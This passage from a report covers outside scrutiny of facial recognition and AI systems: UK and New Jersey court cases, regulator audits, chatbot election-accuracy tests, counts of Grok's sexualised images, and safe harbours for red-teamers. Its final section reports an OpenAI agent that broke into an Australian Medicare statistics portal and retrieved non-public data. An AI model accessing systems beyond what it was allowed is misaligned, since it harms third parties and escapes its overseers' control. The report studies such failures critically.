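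### Bridges and the duty to check for bias

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police in 2018. He said their live cameras had scanned him in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena the following March. He was not on a watchlist and no officer spoke to him, so his case did not depend on a false match.

The High Court rejected Bridges's claim, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). The judges found that South Wales Police's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was therefore flawed. They also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty.

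This duty comes from the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. They have to consider the risk before they adopt a policy and keep considering it afterwards. If they lack the information to do this, they may have to get it.

Bridges did not claim that South Wales Police's software was biased, and the court had no evidence that it was. The High Court thought this gave his argument under the public sector equality duty "an air of unreality". The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying this reasoning "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop public bodies from overlooking information they should consider. The duty is unusually useful to outside groups because they seldom have enough access to prove that software is biased, and they only have to show that the force didn't take reasonable steps to find out.

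One of the force's two main defences was that officers checked every match before acting on it. The judges answered that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and that checking each match did not help the force find out whether its software was biased.

The other defence was a review by Dominic Edgell, a police constable, of 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018, of which 208 were false. He saw no bias. White people made up about 98% of both the correct alerts and the false ones. But nobody could calculate a false positive rate for each race, because the system had deleted the faces that set off no alert, leaving no record of how many people of each race had walked past. A test with volunteers, like the one Essex Police later commissioned, would have avoided this problem.

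Edgell's figures for men and women look less reassuring, with 66% of the alerts for men false, compared with 82% for women. This gap doesn't prove bias either, because the share of false alerts will be higher for women if fewer wanted women walk past the cameras. Many of the women's false alerts also involved the same two faces on the watchlist.

The force already had reason to suspect that accuracy differed between groups. Its own documents said that children would not normally go on watchlists because the system was less accurate on young faces.

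NEC, the vendor, could have supplied some of the missing information. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, pointed out that the force did not appear to know what was in NEC's training photographs and so would struggle to tell whether the software was biased. A manager from an NEC subsidiary replied that the training set had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but said its exact makeup was commercially sensitive. Jain said this was not enough to rule out bias.

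The judges did not order NEC to release anything. They said its secrecy "may be understandable" but did not excuse the force, which could not pass its legal duty on to a supplier. A vendor's secrecy is therefore a legal risk for its customers. A police force that can't find out how a vendor trained its software has to test it or have someone independent do so. Test results are arguably better evidence than details of the training data, since a balanced training set doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

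The lawsuit also produced new evidence, since the force obtained the manager's statement only in response to it. But the court only declared that the force had broken the law. It did not order the force to stop using the cameras or to test the software. The judges hoped that other forces would do everything reasonable to check for bias, yet the assessment that Big Brother Watch obtained from Essex Police in 2025 relied on tests of other algorithms.

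### Thompson and Carlo

On 23 February 2024, facial recognition cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a picture of his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother, who was on bail over an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. A picture of his passport on his phone helped confirm his identity. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch saw the mistake happen, and she and Thompson sued in May 2024.

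Thompson and Carlo's original claim challenged the policy in force when police stopped Thompson. The Metropolitan Police had decided in March to review that policy, and replaced it on 11 September. The pair added a challenge to the new policy in November. In December, the two sides agreed to end the original claim, and Thompson received a payment. That left only the challenge to the new policy, so the High Court never ruled on whether police had treated Thompson lawfully.

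Their lawyers made essentially one argument, that the new policy left officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras. They said it therefore lacked the clarity that human rights law requires of any rule allowing the state to interfere with privacy or protest. They accepted that police had the power to use live facial recognition. They did not argue that its use was disproportionate, perhaps because the judges in Bridges had called the effect on a passer-by negligible. They also did not rely on the equality duty, although Bridges had won on it.

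Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* on 21 April 2026, reasoning that a broad power can be lawful if clear rules prevent arbitrary decisions. The Metropolitan Police's policy allows facial recognition cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests a particular person will be present. To find crime hotspots, the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and identifies those in the top quarter of their area for crime or growth in crime. The policy also limits who can go on each watchlist and requires officers to refuse to authorise disproportionate deployments.

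The claimants objected that officers could also use "operational experience" to choose a hotspot. The judges took this to mean the force's collective knowledge of crime in London, not one officer's hunch.

Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, calculated for the claimants that the policy allowed cameras in 85% of London. After police criticism, he counted only roads and paths and got 62%. The police got 7.6% by dividing the usable public space in crime hotspots by the whole area of London, including buildings, gardens and the Thames. The estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to. If roads and paths cover about 15% of the city, 7.6% of London is about half of them, which is close to the 52% of roads and paths that Utley found in hotspots before he added the routes leading to them. The judges excluded his reports because a policy can cover most of a city without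 being arbitrary.

The judges also excluded two of Carlo's witness statements. Carlo had watched many deployments, but much of what she wrote was opinion, which courts generally accept only from impartial experts. Some of her factual observations were irrelevant because they concerned how officers behaved in practice, and the claim was about the wording of the policy. Campaigners who watch deployments therefore need to keep factual notes, and their lawyers need to plead a case that makes those notes relevant.

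### Evidence of bias that never reached the judges

Thompson was worried that police used the cameras more in areas with large Black communities. His barrister argued that the policy could lead to this, and the judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful. But they rejected the argument because the claimants had not developed it, saying the barrister had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk. The ruling therefore does not establish that the cameras treat everyone equally.

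Nobody showed the judges the text of the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of the force's software. They relied on a police director's statement, which the claimants did not dispute, that the test had found no statistically significant differences by sex or race. That statement may be true but prove little, because the test produced only eight false positives, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference between groups.

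In describing the force's accuracy, the judges gave the number of false alerts but not the race of the people involved. In the year to September 2025, eight of the ten people involved in false alerts were Black. The claimants also noticed that some watchlists for different places were exactly the same size, which suggests that the force had reused them. The judges agreed that this may have happened, but could not rule on it because the claim had not raised it.

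The case put useful figures on the record. In July 2024, the force raised its match threshold from 0.60 to 0.62 and then 0.64. From January to 10 September that year, 2.1% of alerts were false, compared with none of the 453 alerts in the rest of the year. By the rule of thumb for tests without errors, the underlying share of false alerts in the later period was probably below 0.7%, so the improvement looks real. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, joined the case and analysed 130 deployments. The average watchlist held 15,537 people, and a typical deployment found about nine of them.

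Thompson has said he intends to appeal, according to a May 2026 commentary by the legal academic William Page for the media law blog Inforrm. Page called the weak discrimination argument a "missed opportunity". The claimants may have kept the case narrow for practical reasons, since a broader one would have cost more and needed data that the force had not published. The judges declined to consider fixed cameras like those in Croydon, so a later case could still challenge them.

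### What defendants can find out

American prosecutors must disclose evidence that could help the defence, so a criminal defendant has a stronger claim than most outsiders to the details of a particular facial recognition search. Francisco Arteaga's case tested how much prosecutors must disclose about the technology.

In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. State analysts found no match for him and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York City police, whose search returned Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked Arteaga out from sets of photographs, although one of them had not been there during the robbery.

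Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the software's name, version, source code and error rates, the original and edited probe images, the list of candidates, and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied material for two, including the first ten candidates from each search with their scores. The trial judge refused to order the rest, reasoning that the software had only supplied a photograph and that the witnesses had made the identification.

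In June 2023, the Superior Court of New Jersey's Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga*. The judges pointed out that if the software had suggested the wrong man, the witnesses would have had no picture of the real robber to choose, so the reliability of the search affected the reliability of the identification. The search's other candidates might also include the real robber. Prosecutors had argued that Arteaga should seek the information from New York himself, but the judges told them to get it because New York's analysts had worked on the case at the prosecutors' request.

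Arteaga still did not get the information. Prosecutors had not claimed during the appeal that they were unable to obtain it, but afterwards they said they couldn't provide it, largely because the search had taken place in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). Arteaga then took the guilty plea that let him go home. He recalls being hugged by another prisoner, who said the ruling had won his own release. But public defenders told New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were still withholding such information.

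In June 2026, the state's Supreme Court unanimously limited what the Arteaga ruling requires. The case, *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), concerned a murder in Jersey City. An informant had given police a man's nickname and Instagram username, and officers used his profile picture for facial recognition searches. One search ranked Tybear Miles eighth out of ten candidates, and another returned five pictures of him as the top five results. The state police had no record of any request for a search, so it was unclear where the results had come from.

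The trial judge had ordered prosecutors to produce the same 13 items as in Arteaga's case. The Supreme Court said judges should not use that list as a fixed checklist. But in most cases, defendants need at least basic information about the software and how police used it. This includes the software's name and version, published error rates, details of the database and the operator, the probe image with any edits, and the pictures the software matched. If prosecutors show good reason to protect a trade secret such as source code, the defendant must show a particular need for it.

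This limit may hurt defendants less than it seems to. Facial recognition software learns much of its behaviour from training photographs, so the source code alone would not show how often the software is wrong. An expert who knows the software's version can look for NIST's test results, and one who has the probe image can judge whether it was good enough to search. Defendants would find it harder to do without details of the training data. Arteaga's expert had called those details critical, and a vendor could claim that they are secret too.

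EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), from a privacy group that filed arguments in the case, describes the ruling as requiring prosecutors to disclose any use of the technology. The court worded its ruling more cautiously. Miles, like Arteaga, already knew about the search, so the ruling may do less for people whose police reports don't mention one. The court also left trial judges to decide what happens if prosecutors can't produce the information, which was the problem that defeated Arteaga.

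### The Information Commissioner's audits

A court case usually concerns one person or one policy, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can examine several police forces. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can order a force to hand over information, let inspectors into its buildings and show them how staff use a system. It also audits forces by agreement. In its 2025 and 2026 audits of police facial recognition, it made 107 recommendations across forces and 29 for the Metropolitan Police.

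These totals don't show how serious the problems were, because one recommendation might concern a gap in a form and another an untested algorithm. Outside groups can learn more by using freedom of information law to ask each force which recommendations it has carried out and what evidence it has. The ICO's work has already revealed facts that forces had not publicised, such as the pause in Essex.

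An outside group can complain to the ICO but can't require an audit. The FTC, which used Rite Aid's own alert data against the company, also chooses its own cases. An audit also doesn't make all the evidence public. The 2018 act restricts what ICO staff may reveal about identifiable people and businesses, so a vendor's unpublished test results could stay confidential.

Regulators can also help outsiders in court. In Bridges, the ICO joined the case and criticised the force's data protection assessment. The judges thought some of these criticisms were unfair but agreed that the assessment was inadequate.

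### The government's plan

In November 2026, the Home Office announced new laws on police facial recognition. A new independent regulator would advise on standards and scrutinise how police use the technology. In extreme cases, its action could lead to a court injunction against a force. The government also promised a legal code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses, including shops.

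The Home Office's proposal would require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race for any technology that police use. This could be a stronger safeguard than the equality duty, which requires only reasonable steps. If the law had required testing before deployment, Essex could not have used its cameras on the street until an independent tester had checked them. But the Home Office did not say when the tests must take place, which thresholds they must cover or how large a gap would count as bias.

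Police would also be limited to using facial recognition where officers believe wanted people could be present. Bridges's lawyers had asked for a stricter rule, requiring reasonable suspicion or a real probability that the people sought would be there, but the courts did not think the law required it. "Could be present" is an easy test to meet in a city the size of London, so the rule's effect will depend on the final wording.

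The plan as announced gives outside groups no new right to data. The Home Office did not promise to publish the bias tests or deployment logs, to let researchers test the software, or to tell people when a face search had led police to them. Outside groups would still depend on records requests, lawsuits and whatever the regulator chose to release. Parliament could change this by requiring police to publish every test in full, with the software version, the threshold and the number of errors for each group. Outsiders could then check a force's claims about bias without suing.

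## Testing chatbots and other public AI models from outside

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot questions, so an outside group can start testing one without a lawsuit or the company's permission, but working out what the answers prove is harder.

### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a face matcher

Facial recognition software normally gives the same score every time it compares the same two pictures. A chatbot generates its words partly at random, so it may give the right voting deadline in one conversation and the wrong one in the next. A single wrong answer shows that the mistake can happen, but not how often it does.

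Companies also adjust and replace their models, often without notice. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers often need continued access to a model that stays the same. Without that access, testers who repeat their questions a month later and get better answers can't tell whether the company fixed the problem they reported or replaced the model for other reasons.

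Most people use a chatbot through a website or phone app, but programmers can reach the same model through a developer interface, or API, which lets their own software send it questions. Testers like the API because they can automate thousands of questions, which the terms of consumer apps often forbid. But the app may have filters, web search or background instructions that the API lacks. When a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model produced the refusal, a separate filter blocked the question, or the app cut off the answer.

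Some harms may also appear only in long conversations. A chatbot might respond sensibly to a distressed person's first message but badly to the fiftieth, after hours of agreeing with them. Testing for this requires someone to write or simulate the user's messages, and the results depend on how realistic those messages are.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 uses. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one use and *n* the number of independent tests. The chance that one test goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* tests do is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

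| Tests | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

If a chatbot fails about once in every 10,000 uses, a team that runs 1,000 tests will probably see nothing wrong. But if people use the chatbot ten million times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day.

The rule of thumb for tests without errors comes from the same formula. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible after *n* clean tests satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the team can say only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the true rate in this example.

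Somebody also has to read the answers. At one minute each, 30,000 answers would take one person about 12 weeks of full-time work. Testers often use another AI model to sort them, but when real failures are rare, most of the flagged answers can be false alarms, as with live cameras looking for a few wanted people. The 30,000 answers would contain about three real failures, and a sorting model that wrongly flagged 1 answer in 1,000 would add about 30 false alarms.

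The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Asking one question 30,000 times reveals very little about how a model answers other questions. Many researchers instead look for failures on purpose by writing prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, a method called red teaming. Red teaming can find a rare failure in an afternoon, but it can't show how often ordinary users would run into it.

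### Seven chatbots and the American midterms

AI services give wrong answers about voting often enough for an outside group to measure. Before the American elections of November 2026, a nonprofit hired Dewey Digital to put voters' questions to seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report the interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

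The researchers chose 63 close races for Congress and state governor. To ask what voters ask, they took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The questions covered the candidates, their policies, the likely winners and the voting rules. By 20 October, they had collected 151,872 answers.

In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or misstated a fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The share of answers that were outdated or wrong was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. The other four services averaged about 7%, assuming all seven answered the same number of questions.

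These rates are too high for chance to explain the overall result, but the announcement doesn't give how many answers each service's rate is based on. If Claude's rate came from 100 answers, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points.

Testers need to report refusals as well as errors, as these researchers did, because a chatbot that refuses every difficult question will make few mistakes. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers also asked four questions in Spanish. For voting questions, they got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

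The choice of questions also limits the results. People type short phrases into a search engine but may explain their situation to a chatbot. The researchers tested common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races, but their announcement mentions no matching set for Republicans, so the results it reports can't show whether the services treat the two parties alike.

Other tests in 2026 produced very different error rates. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) covers a study of voting questions. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the ballot at addresses in every American county.

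| Test | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | An answer on voting logistics that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | An answer on voting logistics that was outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Nix | An incomplete or outdated answer about voting | Nearly a third |
| Bloomberg Government | An election answer with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
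| Schaul and Duncan | A voter guide that did not say which congressional district the address was in | 48% |
| Bloomberg Government | An election answer that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The tests used different questions and chatbots, so headlines that chatbots get elections wrong "90% of the time" and 6% of the time could both be accurate. The stricter definitions are also easier to dispute, because people can check a registration deadline against an official website but may disagree about whether an answer is biased.

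### The argument about the developer interface

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the nonprofit's test had used the developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results from the web version. NPR reported both statements in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), along with Microsoft's statement that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

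Amazon had made a similar complaint about the threshold in the ACLU's test, but its known police customer used no threshold. Anthropic's objection was stronger, since a voter who wants to know where to vote will normally open the app. But other companies build their own products on the developer interface, and people who use those products may not get the app's safeguards either.

If the web results were as bad as the nonprofit says, the objection does not hold for ordinary users. "Comparable" is vague, though, and publishing both error rates would settle the matter. About 170 questions on each version would give an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 33% from one of 20%. Testers should question both versions on the same day, in case the company updates the model between tests.

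In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and journalists tested five AI models through their developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The organisers acknowledged in a Las Vegas Sun article that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* gives two examples of why this difference matters. Soon after the test, Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to Claude would bring up a pop-up link to a voting information site. The pop-up would not appear in answers collected through the developer interface. OpenAI had promised to direct voters to the website CanIVote.org, but none of the answers that the testers collected from GPT-4 mentioned it. OpenAI may have broken its promise or added the link only to ChatGPT.

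Testers can also check whether a company responds to what they find. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, wrote 817 questions about three state elections in September 2024. It told Microsoft, Google and OpenAI what had gone wrong with their models' answers about the two elections on 1 September, then looked for changes before the third on 22 September. Only Microsoft's answers changed. A company may not be able to fix a model in three weeks, but it can add a warning or a link in that time.

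### One fake pollster and 869 answers

The midterm project shows why testers should keep every answer they collect. On 20 October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up survey results. The nonprofit then searched its stored answers for the firm's name. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that 869 of them quoted a Wedgewood poll, on 83 of the 85 days of collection. Copilot did so 298 times, ChatGPT 258 times and Gemini only 13 times.

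If the researchers had saved only their scores, they could not have gone back to look for an error that nobody knew about in July. Asking the chatbots again might not have reproduced the original answers, because later coverage of the scandal may have changed how they respond.

All 869 answers go back to one dishonest firm, so they are not independent mistakes. Most of them cited websites that collect polls. The New York Times and other established organisations had also picked up the firm's numbers, so the chatbots did no worse than the experts. The answers show how errors from one bad source can spread to several chatbots at once. Schaul and Duncan similarly found that chatbots often repeated errors from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated.

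Some researchers want this kind of monitoring to become permanent. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that policymakers and the public need it to understand how AI affects politics. Chara Podimata, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about an election, told Fortune (2025) that researchers should run similar long studies at every election. Small groups may struggle to pay for both the questions and the people who check the answers.

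### Counting the images that Grok posted

Testers usually have to guess what people ask a chatbot, because the conversations are private. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception, because users of the social network X could ask it to create or alter an image and it posted the result publicly. Around the start of 2026, many users asked it to undress people in photographs. Two outside groups could therefore count what Grok had produced without sending it any requests.

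The New York Times (2026) analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. It used one AI model to pick out images of women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by eye. The Times estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

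The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly between 29 December and 8 January, and sorted them with the help of AI. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised images of adults or children, which suggests a total of about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

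The two estimates are reasonably consistent. The newspaper counted only women, while the campaign group also counted men and children and covered two more days.

With a sample of 20,000, the margin of error on the estimate of three million is only about 30,000 either way. The plausible range for images of children is proportionally wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Sorting mistakes are a bigger risk for such a rare category. If an AI model wrongly put 1 in 400 of the sampled images in this category, it would add 50 false cases, about half the number the group reported in its sample. People therefore need to check every image the model flags. They also need legal advice before they begin, because possessing sexual images of children can be a crime.

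The figures also don't show how many people Grok undressed without their consent. The campaign group warned that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts, or established whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images may have shown invented people, or users who had uploaded pictures of themselves. The headline of MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence, since a deepfake normally means a fake image of a real person.

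Both counts missed anything Grok produced in private. X restricted the image feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January and tightened the limits on 14 January. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly kept producing undressed images of real people after that. Researchers watching only public posts would have seen the numbers fall and might have thought the problem was over.

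### What regulators did about Grok

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X in January, citing "deeply concerning reports" about Grok. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 26 January, the European Commission also opened a formal investigation. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to its network in the EU.

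The campaign group published its count on 22 January, after Ofcom had opened its case and X had restricted the feature, so the count can't have prompted either action. The Commission acted four days after the count, but it had been asking X about Grok since the previous September, when it sent questions about antisemitic posts. The earlier reports by users and journalists probably did more to start the investigations. The counts added an estimate of the scale, which helps a regulator judge how serious a breach is and makes it harder for a company to describe the problem as a few isolated cases.

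Ofcom's investigation has been much slower than X's own changes. In October 2026, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still publishing updates, including *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

### Account bans and safe harbours

Asking a chatbot when the polls close carries little risk for the tester, but red teaming carries more because testers deliberately try to make a model do things the company forbids. Longpre and colleagues examined the terms of seven AI companies in 2024 and found that the terms generally banned such attempts, even by people who wanted to report the flaws. They also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney.

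Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. An artist who showed that the generator could reproduce images from films lost several accounts and the money he had paid for them. The company also added a warning to its terms for people who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

These reports came from the experience of the researchers and their colleagues, so they can't show how common suspensions were. They also leave out anyone who decided not to test a model because of the risk. Even if nobody sues, a suspension can disrupt researchers' other work, since they may need the same account for it.

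Testers could also face legal threats. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by arguing that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. People who tested hiring websites had already worried that computer misuse law could be used against them in the same way.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, delete any private data they came across, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

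Criminals could claim to be researchers, so the proposal would protect only people whose conduct, judged afterwards, had followed the rules. That works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly whether someone asking about a nerve agent is a chemist, a tester or a terrorist. The researchers suggested that universities or nonprofits could approve testers in advance and take responsibility for them, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal. A company could still keep its critics out by picking only friendly universities to approve testers.

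They also said that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time. A company's promise also can't protect a tester from prosecution. In some countries, a person who asks a model for a sexual image of a child commits a crime even if they only want to see whether it refuses. Governments would have to exempt testers from such laws.

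Before the proposal was published, OpenAI responded to a draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to some research on model safety. Even so, none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection, according to a summary of the work by Stanford HAI, a university institute.

In 2025, Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on what happens after somebody finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more than security problems, and a central service to pass reports on. The central service would help because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, and the person who finds it may not know whom to tell.

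### What companies offer testers now

Some of these protections now exist. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, and make limited exceptions to their terms of service. They also promise to support a tester if somebody else sues over authorised work. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so testers can check for it before they start.

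HackerOne's safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, so if a shop builds its chatbot on another company's model, the shop's promise may not bind that company. The announcement also doesn't include an explicit promise to keep testers' accounts open, which was half of the 2024 proposal.

Some companies also pay for reports. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for reports of abuse and safety problems that aren't security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It pays up to $7,500 for serious problems that are "consistently reproducible", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. That condition sensibly screens out weak reports, but a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses wouldn't meet it, however serious the failure is. Infosecurity Magazine adds that the programme excludes tricks that only make a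 model use rude language or repeat easily found information.

OpenAI runs a separate programme for biological risks. According to OpenAI, testers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is justified when a report could help someone make a weapon. But newsrooms and campaign groups usually test products to tell the public what they find, and under such an agreement the company may decide how much the public learns.

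### Access to company data under European law

With access to a company's own records, testers could look for rare failures directly instead of estimating them from outside. A million stored answers would contain about 100 examples of a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data from very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services on 31 August 2026.

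*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of data access for researchers. Article 40(4) lets officially vetted researchers request data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or children. Article 40(12) lets other researchers, including those at nonprofits, get data that is already publicly accessible on the service. The new duties start in January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

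It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The Commission designated it as a search engine, based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had argued for designation since 2023, think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but they accept that the question is open. If OpenAI disputes this, a court may have to decide.

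The right to public data may also be less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network. Posts on X are public, so the law could help researchers repeat the Grok counts. Most conversations with ChatGPT are private, which leaves little for researchers to collect under Article 40(12). Vetted researchers could ask for more, but people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and crimes, so OpenAI would have strong grounds to insist on removing personal details first. The research must also concern risks in the EU, so a study of wrong answers about voting could qualify if it covered a German election, but not if it covered only voting in Arizona.

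Some signs suggest that researchers will be able to use these rights. AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little data, according to IT-Online. These rules generally won't cover chatbots with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so researchers will still have to test those one question at a time.

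## Discovering failures inside AI companies and in the work of AI agents

Anyone can catch a chatbot giving the wrong voting deadline, but some AI failures happen where the public can't see them. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. Their staff also put models through enormous numbers of training exercises and tests. A safe harbour for testers doesn't help here, because outsiders can't log in to these systems.

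Many of these models work as agents, carrying out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as searching websites or running programs. An agent can therefore harm people who have nothing to do with the company. If it breaks into a stranger's server, the company may not notice, and the stranger may not know that an AI did it or that anyone broke in at all.

### Eighty-three days

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November, after a senator asked for them. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried to get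 unpublished data from another health agency and failed. It then got into the Medicare website and retrieved public and non-public data.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
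| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a security weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office had learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announced it | 97 |

Some accounts give a delay of 84 days, because it was still 18 June in America when the agent got in.

Nobody seems to have known about the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days before Services Australia did. That delay was far shorter than the 14 months for which British police chiefs knew about their software's bias before the public did, but the portal's security hole was open the whole time.

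OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or passwords. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

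Services Australia was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the agency didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

The 54 days are easier to excuse than the 29, because OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", more than anyone could read. If software searched a billion runs and wrongly flagged only one in a million, staff would still have 1,000 false alarms to check. But a company creates this problem for itself when it chooses to run agents with internet access on this scale, and the people whose servers the agents visit have no part in that choice.

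### Who found the other incidents

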